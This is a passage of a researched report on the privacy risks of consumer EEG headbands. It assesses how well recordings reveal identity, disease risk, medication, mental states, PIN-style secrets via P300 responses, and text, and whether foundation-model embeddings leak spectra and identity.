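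The results of the second experiments are harder to explain. Any identity test needs the same people in the training and test data, because a program can't recognize someone it has never encountered. Identity accuracy was 0.718, so recognition alone should have given about 0.81 for age if the age test had divided the data the same way, but age accuracy was only 0.322. Gomasta and colleagues may have tested age and sex on new people and identity on familiar ones, though their paper doesn't confirm this. If they did, the 0.691 for sex would be the more realistic estimate for a stranger, but 36 people are too few to make it precise.

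A company can infer the age of a customer who never entered it only if its program works on new people. Banville and colleagues measured their error of 7.6 years on new people, so it is much better evidence about headbands than the 0.789 in *NeuroPriv*.

### Epilepsy and sleep disorders

Doctors rely on EEG more for epilepsy than for almost any other condition. During a seizure, large groups of brain cells fire together and produce strong rhythmic waves. Between seizures, many patients' recordings contain brief, sharp spikes. Thapa and colleagues tested how well SleepFM-2 could find the stretches that contain a seizure in a public collection of recordings from young patients at Boston Children's Hospital. The AUROC was 0.978, although they had trained the model on sleep recordings and added only a simple linear formula for this task.

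Finding a seizure in a patient's recording is easier than discovering that an unknown headband user has epilepsy. The user may not have a seizure while wearing the headband, and epileptic spikes often come from a small part of the brain that may be far from the headband's four sensors. A program that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal half-minute windows would also raise about ten false alarms a night in a healthy person, since eight hours contain 960 such windows.

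In sleep apnea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow. SleepFM separated patients with moderate or severe apnea from those with mild or no apnea with 87 percent accuracy, and sorted patients into four severity levels with 69 percent accuracy. The laboratories measured breathing and blood oxygen directly. Headbands don't measure airflow, but EEG can detect the brief awakenings that apnea causes. Blood oxygen also often dips after pauses in breathing, and Muse lists blood-oxygen measurement (SpO₂) as a feature of its Athena headband.

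Recording many nights with a headband would also help detect apnea. A single night in a laboratory can miss it because, as *Sleep electroencephalography as a window into future brain health* points out, apnea is much worse on some nights than on others.

Insomnia is harder to infer, as Kyllönen and colleagues' result suggests, partly because doctors diagnose it from what patients say about their sleep.

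### Dementia, Parkinson's disease and other future illness

Alzheimer's disease slows the brain's dominant rhythms and disrupts coordination between regions, according to the review *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models* (Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos, 2025). People with the disease also have weaker slow waves and fewer spindles during sleep. REM sleep behavior disorder, in which the muscles don't relax as they should and people act out their dreams, is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease. Doctors confirm the disorder with muscle sensors on the chin or limbs, which headbands lack.

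The SleepFM work is the broadest test of what one night's sleep recording can predict. Thapa and colleagues linked the sleep recordings of Stanford patients to their later health records. They counted a patient as a case if the first diagnosis came more than seven days after the recording. They measured performance with the C-index, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who developed the disease earlier. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

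SleepFM scored at least 0.75 for 130 of 1,041 conditions, including 0.85 for dementia and 0.89 for Parkinson's disease. SleepFM-2 scored at least 0.75 for 188 of 939 conditions, both in patients at Stanford and in a separate group from Harvard. Its scores for Parkinson's disease were 0.92 at Stanford and 0.85 at Harvard, and for dementia 0.89 and 0.84.

Both models received each patient's age and sex along with the sleep data, and SleepFM-2 also received body mass index (BMI). The results for nearly 200 diseases therefore don't show how well sleep data alone can predict them. Old age alone, for example, predicts dementia well. The table compares SleepFM with a simpler program that received only age, sex, BMI and ethnicity.

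| C-index at Stanford | Without sleep data | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Senile dementia | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Respiratory failure | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Developmental delays | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Averaged over all 939 conditions, SleepFM-2 raised the C-index from 0.683 to 0.721 at Stanford and from 0.665 to 0.706 at Harvard. This means that adding a night of sleep-laboratory recordings helped the model rank about 40 more pairs of patients correctly out of every thousand. The improvement is large for some diseases, but a company that knows a customer's age already has much of the predictive information.

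The predictions are also less specific than the number of conditions suggests. After removing the effects of age, sex and BMI from SleepFM-2's risk scores, Thapa and colleagues found that a single factor explained about 56 percent of the remaining variation across all the diseases. Patients who scored high on this factor had a higher predicted risk of nearly every disease. The model thus gives each person something like a general health score, plus a smaller amount of information about particular diseases.

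High general risk was associated with less distinct sleep stages and with weaker coordination between signals from the front and back of the head in the sleep spindle frequency range. A headband might detect the less distinct sleep stages, but it can't measure the weaker coordination if it has no sensors at the back.

Much of the information about future disease comes from outside the brain. When SleepFM-2 used only one type of sensor at a time, it predicted disease best from the ECG in the Stanford data and from a belt that measures breathing effort in the Harvard data. The Stanford data also included an optical pulse sensor, which did better than any single EEG channel. Newer Muse headbands have such a sensor, so their pulse data may reveal as much about a customer's future health as the EEG. For neurological and mental disorders, though, SleepFM relied most on signals from electrodes on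 the head and beside the eyes.

A simpler approach uses the gap between a person's real age and the age estimated from their EEG. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Machine Learning–Based Sleep Electroencephalographic Brain Age Index and Dementia Risk*, combined five long-term studies with 7,105 older adults. Each ten years that the age estimated from sleep EEG exceeded real age was associated with a 39 percent higher risk of dementia. This held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, other illnesses, thinking ability at the time and the main risk gene for Alzheimer's disease.

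That is useful for research, but it reveals little about one person. If 10 in 100 people of a certain age would normally develop dementia, about 14 in 100 of those whose EEG looks ten years too old would. The age estimated from EEG also varies from night to night. *Sleep electroencephalography as a window* cites a study by Hogan and colleagues that found a standard deviation of 7.5 years between nights, and Banville and colleagues report that averaging four nights reduced this to 3 years. Recording every night with a headband could therefore give a more reliable estimate than recording one night in a laboratory.

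Researchers have adapted the method to headbands. *Sleep-Based Brain Age Is Reduced in Advanced Inner Engineering Meditators* retrained Sun and colleagues' model to use only electrodes at the front of the head. This should work because sleep waves involve most of the brain at once, so the front and the back carry similar information. The meditators' EEG looked younger than their age, but nobody had recorded them before they took up meditation, so people with younger-looking brains may be more likely to keep meditating.

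Interaxon also offers brain-age estimates, with a typical error of about seven years according to a July 2026 Muse press release. Muse bases this partly on work by Banville and colleagues, who had no information about the users' health. To predict dementia or any other disease from headband data, a company would need diagnoses to train on as well as recordings. Interaxon could get diagnoses from a hospital partner or by asking its customers. Neurable invites users to disclose conditions such as ADHD, which would produce this kind of data. Muse's 2025 press release describes its goal as a platform for "brain-based diagnostics", so medical labels may eventually be added to the archive.

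### Medication, alcohol and drugs

Drugs that act on the brain can change the EEG within an hour. Benzodiazepines, sedatives prescribed for anxiety and insomnia, strengthen beta waves and spindles and weaken slow waves. Many antidepressants reduce REM sleep. Alcohol at bedtime tends to delay REM sleep, and makes sleep lighter and more broken later in the night.

These are average effects, and natural differences between people can hide them. If Maria's beta waves are strong, she may have taken a sedative, or they may be normal for her. A company with a year of her recordings could look for changes from her usual level. A sudden and lasting rise in beta waves would be much better evidence that she had started a new medication, although a firmware update or a new headband could produce a similar jump.

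There is little evidence on whether EEG can reveal medication use. Sun and colleagues found that people who took drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure had older-looking sleep EEG. The finding doesn't show whether the drugs or the illnesses changed the EEG. An insurer might not care which, because either would suggest that a customer has a chronic illness.

The best evidence on substance use again comes from SleepFM-2. It predicted later diagnoses of addiction and related disorders with a C-index of 0.67 at Stanford and 0.68 at Harvard, compared with about 0.54 and 0.55 from age, sex and BMI alone. The sleep recording therefore contributed most of the information, unlike with dementia. But the model put about a third of patient pairs in the wrong order, and it used the full set of laboratory sensors on sleep clinic patients. Predicting a later diagnosis is also a different task from detecting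 whether someone drank last night.

### Depression and ADHD

Mental illness affects sleep, so sleep recordings carry some information about it. SleepFM predicted diagnoses of mental disorders within six years with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for predictions from age, sex, BMI and ethnicity. SleepFM-2 raised the C-index for anxiety by 0.04 at Stanford and 0.08 at Harvard. Gains of this size can help researchers study groups of patients, but they don't make the predictions nearly accurate enough to diagnose an individual.

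Researchers have linked mood to frontal alpha asymmetry, the difference in waking alpha power between the left and right sides of the forehead. Strong alpha waves usually mean that the brain area beneath is less active. According to one theory, people whose right side is more active than the left tend to withdraw from unpleasant things and feel more negative emotion.

Hashemi and colleagues found this pattern in Muse users. In their fitted values for 42-year-olds during meditation, alpha power was about 9 percent lower on the right than on the left in men, and about 16 percent lower in women. They suggest the pattern may arise because many people buy the headband to improve their mental well-being. But they had no information about anyone's mood. They also note that other researchers have questioned the theory, so an advertiser who used the asymmetry to find depressed customers would be relying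 on a disputed sign.

Researchers have long studied the ratio of theta to beta waves in ADHD. The ratio is higher on average in some groups of children with the diagnosis, and a headband can measure it easily. But theta waves also increase when people are drowsy, and the ratio changes with age, so a high ratio could have causes other than ADHD.

Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos describe this as a general problem. Different psychiatric conditions have overlapping effects on the EEG, so even a clearly abnormal recording may not indicate which condition a person has. EEG also picks up almost nothing directly from the amygdala and hippocampus, deep brain regions important in fear and anxiety. Their signals shrink at least a hundredfold before reaching the scalp.

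### Personality and cognitive ability

The claims about personality go furthest beyond the evidence. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) write in *Beyond neural data* that researchers have predicted sexual orientation, personality, drug use and mental health conditions with "remarkable accuracy". But they are referring to EEG, eye-tracking and heart data together. Eye-tracking can show whose picture a person looks at longest, which a sleep headband can't. Their statement is a fair warning about wearable devices in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone could infer Maria's sexual orientation or personality from a night of EEG.

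There is somewhat more reason to expect a link with cognitive ability. Hashemi and colleagues cite research in which people with a faster alpha peak had better working memory. Sleep EEG may also reveal cognitive ability. The study of meditators cites work by Adra and colleagues, who predicted cognitive performance from sleep EEG about as well with only the front electrodes as with electrodes across the head. If that holds for consumer devices, recording only from the forehead would do little to prevent this inference.

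Age complicates these findings because both the alpha peak and many mental abilities decline as people get older. A program could appear to measure ability when it is mostly estimating age. Muse's web page *Predicting your brain age with portable EEG and machine learning* calls brain age a helpful measure for assessing cognitive performance. Banville and colleagues say they had no cognitive test results, so they couldn't examine whether people with older brain-age readings think more slowly.

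### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a company tests all its users for a condition that 1 percent of them have. The test has 80 percent sensitivity, meaning it detects 80 percent of the people who have the condition, and 80 percent specificity, meaning it correctly clears 80 percent of those who don't. Of every 10,000 users, 100 have the condition, and the test detects 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 9,900, which is 1,980 people. Only 80 of the 2,060 positive results are correct, or about 4 percent.

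With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the share of users who have the condition, the share of positive results that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

| Users with the condition | Correct positives per 10,000 users | False positives per 10,000 users | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
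| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |

*Real-world deployment of remote sleep monitoring technologies reveals distinct patterns* used a sensor under the mattress, which doesn't record brainwaves, to distinguish people with dementia from others. Its sensitivity was 76 percent and its specificity 75 percent, which are realistic figures for home monitoring. If 5 percent of the people tested had dementia, about 14 percent of those who tested positive would have it.

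A positive result is more likely to be correct when other information has already narrowed the group to people who more often have the condition. Dementia is very rare among 43-year-olds but common among people in their late eighties, so the same positive result is much more likely to be correct for an older customer. Many people buy a sleep headband because they sleep badly, so a test for insomnia among these customers may be closer to the bottom row of the table than a test for epilepsy would be.

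### Why poor predictions can still do harm

A test too inaccurate for diagnosis could still be profitable for an insurer or advertiser. In the example with 1 percent of users affected, 3.9 percent of people with a positive result have the condition, about 15 times the rate among people with a negative result (0.25 percent). An insurer that charged everyone with a positive result more could make money, even though it would overcharge 1,980 healthy people for every 80 who are ill.

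An advertiser needs even less accuracy. A company that sells memory supplements would reach almost four times as many affected people per thousand viewers by advertising to the flagged group instead of to everyone. Each mistake costs the advertiser a fraction of a cent, but if Maria is wrongly flagged, she could see months of advertisements suggesting that her memory is failing.

Many makers of wearable devices have privacy policies that could allow such uses. Magee and colleagues reviewed the policies of 17 brands of brain-computer interfaces, virtual-reality headsets and fitness wearables. Six explicitly allow personal data to be used for marketing, and two of these, Samsung and WHOOP, indicate that this includes biometric data. Nine of the companies that collect such data share de-identified or aggregate data with other firms. The review doesn't show that any company has used EEG to set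 a price or choose an advertisement.

None of this requires Maria's name. She would probably never learn that she was paying more because of a prediction, so she couldn't challenge it by showing that she is healthy.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Sleep electroencephalography as a window* comments on a study of dementia risk in which one of the groups was 99 percent non-Hispanic White, and warns that such risk scores could worsen existing inequalities if they don't work equally well for everyone. In Hashemi and colleagues' study of headband users, 73 percent were men and fewer than 2 percent were 70 or older. If a company trained a program on such customers, its data would include very few of the people most likely to develop dementia.

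## What can EEG reveal about mental states and thoughts?

An EEG headband can show roughly how alert its wearer is and, less reliably, how hard they are concentrating. An app that controls what the wearer sees can also test whether a face or a date means something to them, although its guesses are often wrong. No published system can read thoughts as sentences from scalp EEG, and much of the text produced by systems that attempt this comes from a language model instead of the brain signal.

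Drowsiness or mental effort lasts for minutes and changes the power spectrum throughout, so a program can look for it in any stretch of signal. The brain's response to a picture ends within a second, and a program can find it only if given the time the picture appeared. To read a thought, a program would have to choose among thousands of possible words, usually without a record of when each one came to mind.

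### Alertness, effort and emotion

In the studies that Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos reviewed, theta waves near the front midline of the head grow stronger as people hold more information in memory, and alpha waves weaken when people pay attention. Researchers use frontal alpha asymmetry, the disputed left-right difference described earlier, to judge how pleasant an emotion is, and beta and gamma waves to judge how intense it is (its "arousal").

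These markers are ambiguous. Theta waves also grow and alpha waves fade as someone falls asleep, so a program that relied on them alone could confuse hard thinking with dozing. Tense jaw muscles add fast activity that can look like arousal. Stress has no marker of its own in this list, so a program would have to infer it from signs of an intense, unpleasant feeling, perhaps with help from the pulse sensor in newer headbands.

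As with traits, accuracy depends heavily on whether the program has trained on the person. In *Practical flow state detection*, Beiramvand, Koivula and Lipping (2026) tried to detect flow, or complete absorption in a task. They recorded 29 people with a Muse S and 16 with an Emotiv Insight. The participants played Tetris at the speed they found most absorbing and rested with their eyes closed after each game. The program distinguished playing from resting with 97 percent accuracy when the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test data, but with 75 percent accuracy on people it had not trained on.

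Even 75 percent probably overstates how well the program detects flow. It may have detected only the stronger alpha waves that come with closed eyes. Participants also played five minutes for every minute they rested. On recordings in that proportion, a program that labeled everything "flow" would be right 83 percent of the time.

*Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (Yang, Feng and Chen, 2025) describes a harder task, classifying drivers' mental load as low, medium or high. The data were Muse S recordings of 21 people in a driving simulator, who rated their own load. Using two seconds of signal from drivers it had not been trained on, the program was 62.7 percent accurate, compared with 57 to 58 percent for three established neural networks. Guessing would be 33 percent accurate if the three levels were equally common. If they weren't, always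 choosing the most common level would do better than that.

In a third test, Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, analyzed Emotiv EPOC recordings of 11 people who solved reasoning puzzles, worked with numbers and played a video game. For a new person, their program distinguished the easy versions of these tasks from the hard ones 74.75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

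However, Kyprakis and colleagues trained the program for 190 rounds and took its best result on the new person, which inflates the score. Each person contributed 72 recordings. If someone guessed all 72 by coin flip and repeated this 190 times independently, the best attempt would be about 66 percent correct. Successive versions of one program are much more alike than independent sets of guesses, so the real inflation is smaller. But a company couldn't choose the best version for Maria this way unless it already knew the answers.

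In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test of ten brain foundation models on 54 public datasets. They left the models unchanged, trained a simple add-on for each task, and tested it on new people for nearly every task. Most models beat chance on most tasks, but emotional arousal was among the hardest to infer. Lu and colleagues did not name sleep staging as especially difficult. A company that retrained a whole model for one task might get better results.

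### Do calm scores measure calm?

Headband makers turn brainwaves into scores for their customers. *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment* describes how the Muse app plays weather sounds during meditation. A storm means the app has classified the user's thoughts as wandering, light rain means a neutral state, and birdsong means calm focus. According to *Changes in Stress Reduction Following a 28-Day Prostate Cancer Patient Empowerment Program*, the user earns one point for each neutral second and three for each calm one, so five minutes of unbroken calm would earn 900 points.

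Interaxon keeps its formula for "calm" secret, but *Attentional and affective consequences of technology supported mindfulness training* describes it as a combination of frequency bands that the company associates with meditation. In that trial, the app calibrated itself with two short exercises before every session. Maria's score therefore seems to measure her state relative to a few minutes earlier, and it may not be comparable with last week's if she was already tense during the exercises.

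There is some evidence that the scores track attention. The review *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* includes three studies that used the Muse. One linked periods that the headband classed as mind wandering to mistakes in counting breaths. Scores from practice at home also explained about 30 percent of the variance in people's own ratings of traits such as mindfulness and control of attention. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55 and leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. These ratings also describe people's general traits, so a score could correlate with them and still often be wrong about a person's attention in a particular minute.

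For privacy, only the Muse's measurements matter, not whether it delivers the benefits Interaxon claims. *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* points out that there is no systematic evidence yet that devices like the Muse improve focus or sleep. But a score could measure attention fairly well even if using it didn't make anyone calmer.

### How the brain responds to something familiar

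When something meaningful appears among things that aren't, the voltage at the scalp rises by a few millionths of a volt about 300 milliseconds later. Researchers call this response the P300, although it can peak anywhere from 250 to 500 milliseconds after the event. It occurs both when people are watching for a particular item and when they have no task. In a random series of names, a person's own name produces the largest P300, and familiar faces likewise produce a larger P300 than unfamiliar ones.

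A single response is hard to pick out from the rest of the EEG, so an experimenter shows each item many times and averages the signals that follow it. If the background activity is unrelated to the item, averaging n repetitions divides it by √n, so sixteen repetitions reduce it to a quarter, while the P300 stays the same size.

Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used the P300 to extract secrets with a consumer headset. They envisioned a malicious app carrying out the attack. At the time, Emotiv and NeuroSky both ran app stores, and outside developers could read the raw EEG and choose what to show on the screen.

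The researchers tested 28 students wearing an Emotiv EPOC headset, and each question took about 90 seconds. The program flashed digits to find the first digit of a student's PIN, pictures of bank cards and cash machines to find their bank, and the names of the months to find their month of birth. It also flashed faces to find which one the student knew, and maps to find where they lived.

To learn what each student's P300 looked like, the researchers first had the student count how often a certain digit appeared. They also tried a method that didn't need the student's cooperation, in which they mixed a photograph of President Obama with photographs of ten strangers and assumed that everyone would recognize only him. The program then ranked the possible answers to each question by how closely the student's brain responses to them resembled a P300.

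The top-ranked answer for month of birth was correct for almost 60 percent of the students, compared with 8 percent for guessing. For the PIN digit, it was correct for about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and for the other questions it was correct for 20 to 30 percent. With 28 people, 20 percent is five or six correct answers, and guessing would give about three, so the PIN result alone is weak evidence. The month of birth result is much stronger evidence.

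Martinovic and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty the program removed. If there are K equally likely answers, the uncertainty is log₂ K bits. If H bits remain after the program has ranked the answers, the reduction is

1 − H / log₂ K.

The better of the two methods reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15 to 40 percent, depending on the question. For month of birth, it reduced the uncertainty by 43 percent, from 3.6 bits to about 2.0, which is like narrowing twelve months to four.

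The conditions favored the attacker. The students tried to keep still, had memorized a made-up PIN for the experiment, and usually saw the question on the screen before the pictures. For the maps, they also counted how often their own area lit up. An earlier attempt to find each student's bank by flashing logos failed because the students recognized all the logos.

Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018), in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, repeated the PIN test with a 32-electrode laboratory cap and people's real PINs. Eight people each saw their own PIN and five random codes, 150 times per code. A program trained on the same person's EEG could identify the PIN after each code had been shown 5 to 10 times for the easiest people, and 30 to 40 times for the hardest. Without that training, it needed hundreds of responses. For one person, the researchers could not reliably extract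 any information.

A program trained on one person usually failed on another, which makes strangers harder to attack. A program trained on everyone except the target worked better and extracted some information from five of the seven remaining people.

A real thief would also face 10,000 possible codes instead of six. Showing each code ten times, at one per second, would take about 28 hours. Lange and colleagues concluded that PIN theft was not yet a very critical threat. They were more worried about questions with few possible answers, such as which of several faces belongs to a relative.

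### Why this doesn't work on old recordings

In both experiments, the researchers' software chose what appeared on the screen and logged when it appeared. Maria's recording from the night of March 3 has no such log. Her brain may have responded to a passing car or a barking dog, but an analyst wouldn't know when the sound came or what it was, and couldn't average repeated responses to it. The analyst also can't go back and show her ten faces during the recording.

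An analyst could look for such responses in a stored recording if an app had played sounds or shown pictures at known times. The analyst could use the rain and birdsong in the Muse app this way if Interaxon saved when each sound began, although a response to birdsong would reveal little that is private.

The risk is greater with EEG headphones that Maria wears while using a computer. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca warns that the brain's response to a stimulus could reveal how a person's attention and decisions relate to it. A company that knew what was on her screen at each moment could try to work out which headlines or advertisements caught her attention. It could also do this later if it had kept the EEG and screen records.

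### Turning EEG into text

Researchers usually test EEG-to-text systems on people who read sentences while wearing an EEG cap. One part of the system converts the EEG into embeddings, and a language model turns those into words. Language models can write fluent text with almost no input, so a plausible sentence doesn't show that the system decoded anything.

Many researchers have also tested their systems with teacher forcing, in which the system receives the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. Nobody could supply those words in real use. Suppose Maria reads "She was born in New York." Given "She was born in New", the language model can add "York" without using her brainwaves.

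*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) proposed testing models by replacing the EEG with random noise and seeing whether the score drops. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, ran this test on eight models with ZuCo, the field's standard collection of reading data, and none did measurably better with real EEG. On a measure of how many words match the correct sentence, for example, BrainBART scored 39.1 with EEG and 39.5 with noise. Without teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words as the model predicts each new one, it scored 13.8 with EEG and 14.2 with noise.

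*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) describes the same failure in other tests. One earlier model scored identically on EEG and noise, and another wrote grammatical but empty sentences when given only noise.

Some newer systems do seem to use the EEG signal. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes a few keywords from the EEG and then has a language model build a sentence around them. Results with the decoded keywords were much closer to those with the correct keywords than to those with random ones, which suggests that the EEG contributed information.

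That information may not be about meaning, though, because readers' eyes rest longer on rare or long words, and a program can detect these pauses in the recording. *EEGHyena2* (November 2026) still describes EEG as weak evidence about individual words. It leaves tests on new people, and controls for eye movements and word frequency, to future work.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for inner speech under unusually good conditions. They gave seven volunteers five days of meditation training and chose the two who did best on an attention test. Over eight days, these two wore a 128-electrode cap, read sentences word by word and then silently repeated them, some as many as 16 times. The researchers trained a separate program for each person to predict an embedding of the sentence. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with the correct embeddings, compared with 0.07 when given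 noise. The EEG therefore contained some information about language, but far too little to write out a sentence.

The researchers also compared pairs of recordings directly. The table shows the average correlation between the parts of the two signals that matched best.

| Two recordings from | Same sentence | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person, close in time | 21.7% | 21.5% |
| One person, different days | 18.3% | 17.7% |
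| Two people | 14.3% | 14.8% |

The person and the day made a large difference, while the sentence made almost none. The same EEG can therefore distinguish people quite well even though it barely distinguishes their thoughts.

Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, estimating that about 40 times as much data, or some 700 repetitions of every sentence, would bring the method close to the quality of machine translation. They assume that accuracy will keep rising linearly and don't account for changes in a person's EEG over longer periods. Collecting that much data would also require a person to think each sentence about 700 times, which users of consumer headbands don't do.

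It is also hard to tell from scalp EEG what someone is seeing or hearing. In Lu and colleagues' tests on new people, two of the hardest tasks were telling whether someone was looking at a living thing and telling which of two speakers they were listening to. The researchers knew which pictures and voices they had presented, but a company with a recording of a night's sleep wouldn't have that kind of information.

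### What implants and scanners can do

The most impressive results in decoding language come from electrodes inside the skull. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes implants that let people with paralysis produce sentences and synthetic speech by trying to talk. Inner speech is harder to decode. In four people with implants, silently spoken words produced patterns in the brain's movement area that were similar to those for attempted speech, but weaker. Scientific American reports that another team decoded internal dialogue from two people with implants, using an extremely small vocabulary.

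Functional MRI tracks blood flow in the brain without surgery. In one study that Yang, Duan and colleagues discuss, it measured blocks 2 to 3 millimeters wide. The researchers trained a program on scans of people listening to stories, then used it to recover some of the meaning of stories that the same people imagined telling. MEG is much faster than MRI. In another experiment that the survey covers, MEG signals reflected the spelling and meaning of a word shortly before the reader's eyes reached it.

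These results don't apply to a headband. An implant can record from individual cells or small groups of them, and a scanner surrounds the whole head, but a forehead sensor picks up a blurred mixture of signals from many thousands of cells. Better software can extract more information from that mixture, but it can't restore detail that never reached the sensor. Zhang and colleagues also accept that noise in EEG limits how much language any program can recover from it.

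### What a company could infer from its archive

A company can tell from the recordings it already has when Maria fell asleep and how her sleep has changed over the year. It can also calculate scores like the app's calm score for every old meditation session, and apply new formulas that she never agreed to or heard about. As with medication, a change that lasts for weeks is better evidence than a single score.

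Judging workload or emotion would be less reliable, particularly without examples from Maria. She might supply them, as Neurosity's users do when they tag an emotion. If she tagged enough sessions as stressful, a company could train a program on her recordings to look for similar sessions among those she hadn't tagged.

A large archive may also make the programs better for everyone. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the same model design on more and more recordings, and its performance on later tasks kept improving. But Lu and colleagues found that the number of different datasets in training mattered more than the number of hours or people. Chen, Peng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about quantity, because the ten models Lu and colleagues compared also differed in size, design and age. Still, a headband maker's archive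 has many hours of recordings but little variety, since most of them come from the same few sensors on people who are asleep or meditating.

A company can't use this archive to find out which faces Maria recognizes or what she was thinking, because the archive doesn't record what she was shown and four sensors capture too little about language. The company can infer when she is usually alert and which weeks she slept badly, and it can act on either using only code 58213. An employer whose workers wear EEG headbands could infer more, because it knows what each worker was doing at every hour and could compare workers' alertness on the same task.

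## Does an AI model trained on the recordings still expose people?

A trained model can still expose people, but most of the evidence concerns people whose new recordings pass through the model, not those whose recordings trained it. Researchers have recovered features of the power spectrum from the embeddings of three EEG models, and they could often recognize the person too if they had a reference recording. Nobody appears to have shown that an outsider can tell whose EEG was used to pretrain a brain foundation model, or can extract the recordings from it. However, deleting a person's recordings doesn't change a model already trained on them.

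### How developers train a brain foundation model

As described earlier, developers usually hide pieces of a recording and have the model fill the gaps. After each attempt, the training software compares the prediction with the real signal and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output. For a model that predicts raw voltages, a common measure of the error is

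(1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where n is the number of hidden voltages, xᵢ is one of them, and x̂ᵢ is the model's prediction for it. Developers call this stage pretraining. To fine-tune the model for a particular task afterward, they use a smaller set of recordings that experts have labeled.

According to *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, the model CBraMod, trained on about 9,000 hours of Temple University's hospital recordings, predicts the raw signal. LaBraM, trained on about 2,500 hours, instead predicts which of a fixed set of codes best describes each hidden piece of the signal. REVE was trained on about 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people, somewhat more than the 50,000 hours Interaxon used.

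This training helps explain why such models encode identity. To fill a gap in Maria's recording well, a model must use the frequency of her alpha waves and the slope of her spectrum, which also help identify her. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *DEFT* that a simple program could identify people more easily from CBraMod's embeddings than from the raw EEG.

*The Identity Trap* measured how much of the variation in these three models' embeddings came from differences between people. On four datasets, the share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give. Fine-tuning raised the share by 10 to 63 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Adapting a model to a task such as detecting stress may therefore make its embeddings reveal more about identity, although none of these datasets had more than 65 people.

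### Recordings, models and embeddings

A company can share the recordings, the trained model, or the embeddings that the model produces from a new user's EEG. Sharing the recordings carries the risks of matching and trait inference described earlier.

A trained model is a file of parameters. It contains no customer list or folder of recordings, but the recordings influenced the parameters. Some companies have already released such files. Hanley and colleagues report that Neurosity has published a brain foundation model built from Temple University's recordings, probably supplemented with data from its own device.

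An embedding describes the person whose EEG the model processed to produce it. If Maria buys her headband a year after the company finished training its model, the model can still produce embeddings of her sleep. The company might store them to personalize its app, or send them to a partner because it believes they are safer than raw EEG.

There are four main ways in which a model or its embeddings could expose her:

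- Reconstruction means recovering the waveform itself, such as the voltages from Maria's night of March 3.
- Membership inference means working out whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's data, such as whether Maria's EEG was in an archive of epilepsy patients.
- Identity linkage means matching an unnamed embedding to a known person, such as recognizing Maria because a partner company already has an embedding with her name on it.
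- Attribute leakage means recovering a property of the signal or the person, such as whether Maria was asleep.

Testing a model for one kind of exposure doesn't show whether it has the others. For example, an embedding may be too compressed to reconstruct the EEG waveform but still clearly reveal that the person was asleep.

### The June 2026 audit

In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested embeddings from three models (BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT) for several of these risks. The main recordings came from 20 people in a public dataset on real and imagined movement. Tai also tested LaBraM on two-channel sleep recordings of 10 and 13 people, on 54-channel recordings of 18 people, and on 23 cases from a children's hospital dataset.

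The simulated attacker has some EEG recordings and their embeddings, and trains a program to predict a recording's power spectrum from its embedding. The strictest test used people who were not in the program's training data. With the movement recordings, for example, the program trained on 13 people and was tested on the other 7, and Tai repeated this with five different splits of the group.

A program could score above zero by learning what a typical EEG spectrum looks like. Tai therefore trained the same program on random numbers and on embeddings shuffled so they no longer matched their stretches of signal. Each score below is the correlation between the predicted and real spectra minus the higher of the two control results. The identity column gives the result of the best of several matching methods.

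| Model and recordings | People | Spectrum, familiar people | Spectrum, new people | Identity, with references | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, movement | 20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 95% | 5% |
| LaBraM, movement | 20 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 76% | 5% |
| EEGPT, movement | 20 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 65% | 5% |
| LaBraM, 54 channels | 18 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 60% | 6% |
| LaBraM, children | 23 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 44% | 4% |
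| LaBraM, sleep | 13 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 20% | 8% |

The embeddings contain some information about new people's spectra, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation.

The recovered features are signal strengths at different frequencies, not diagnoses, and anyone with the raw recording could calculate them exactly. To infer dementia or depression from them, an attacker would need a second program, which would have all the weaknesses of disease prediction from EEG. Tai did not test whether the embeddings reveal any illness.

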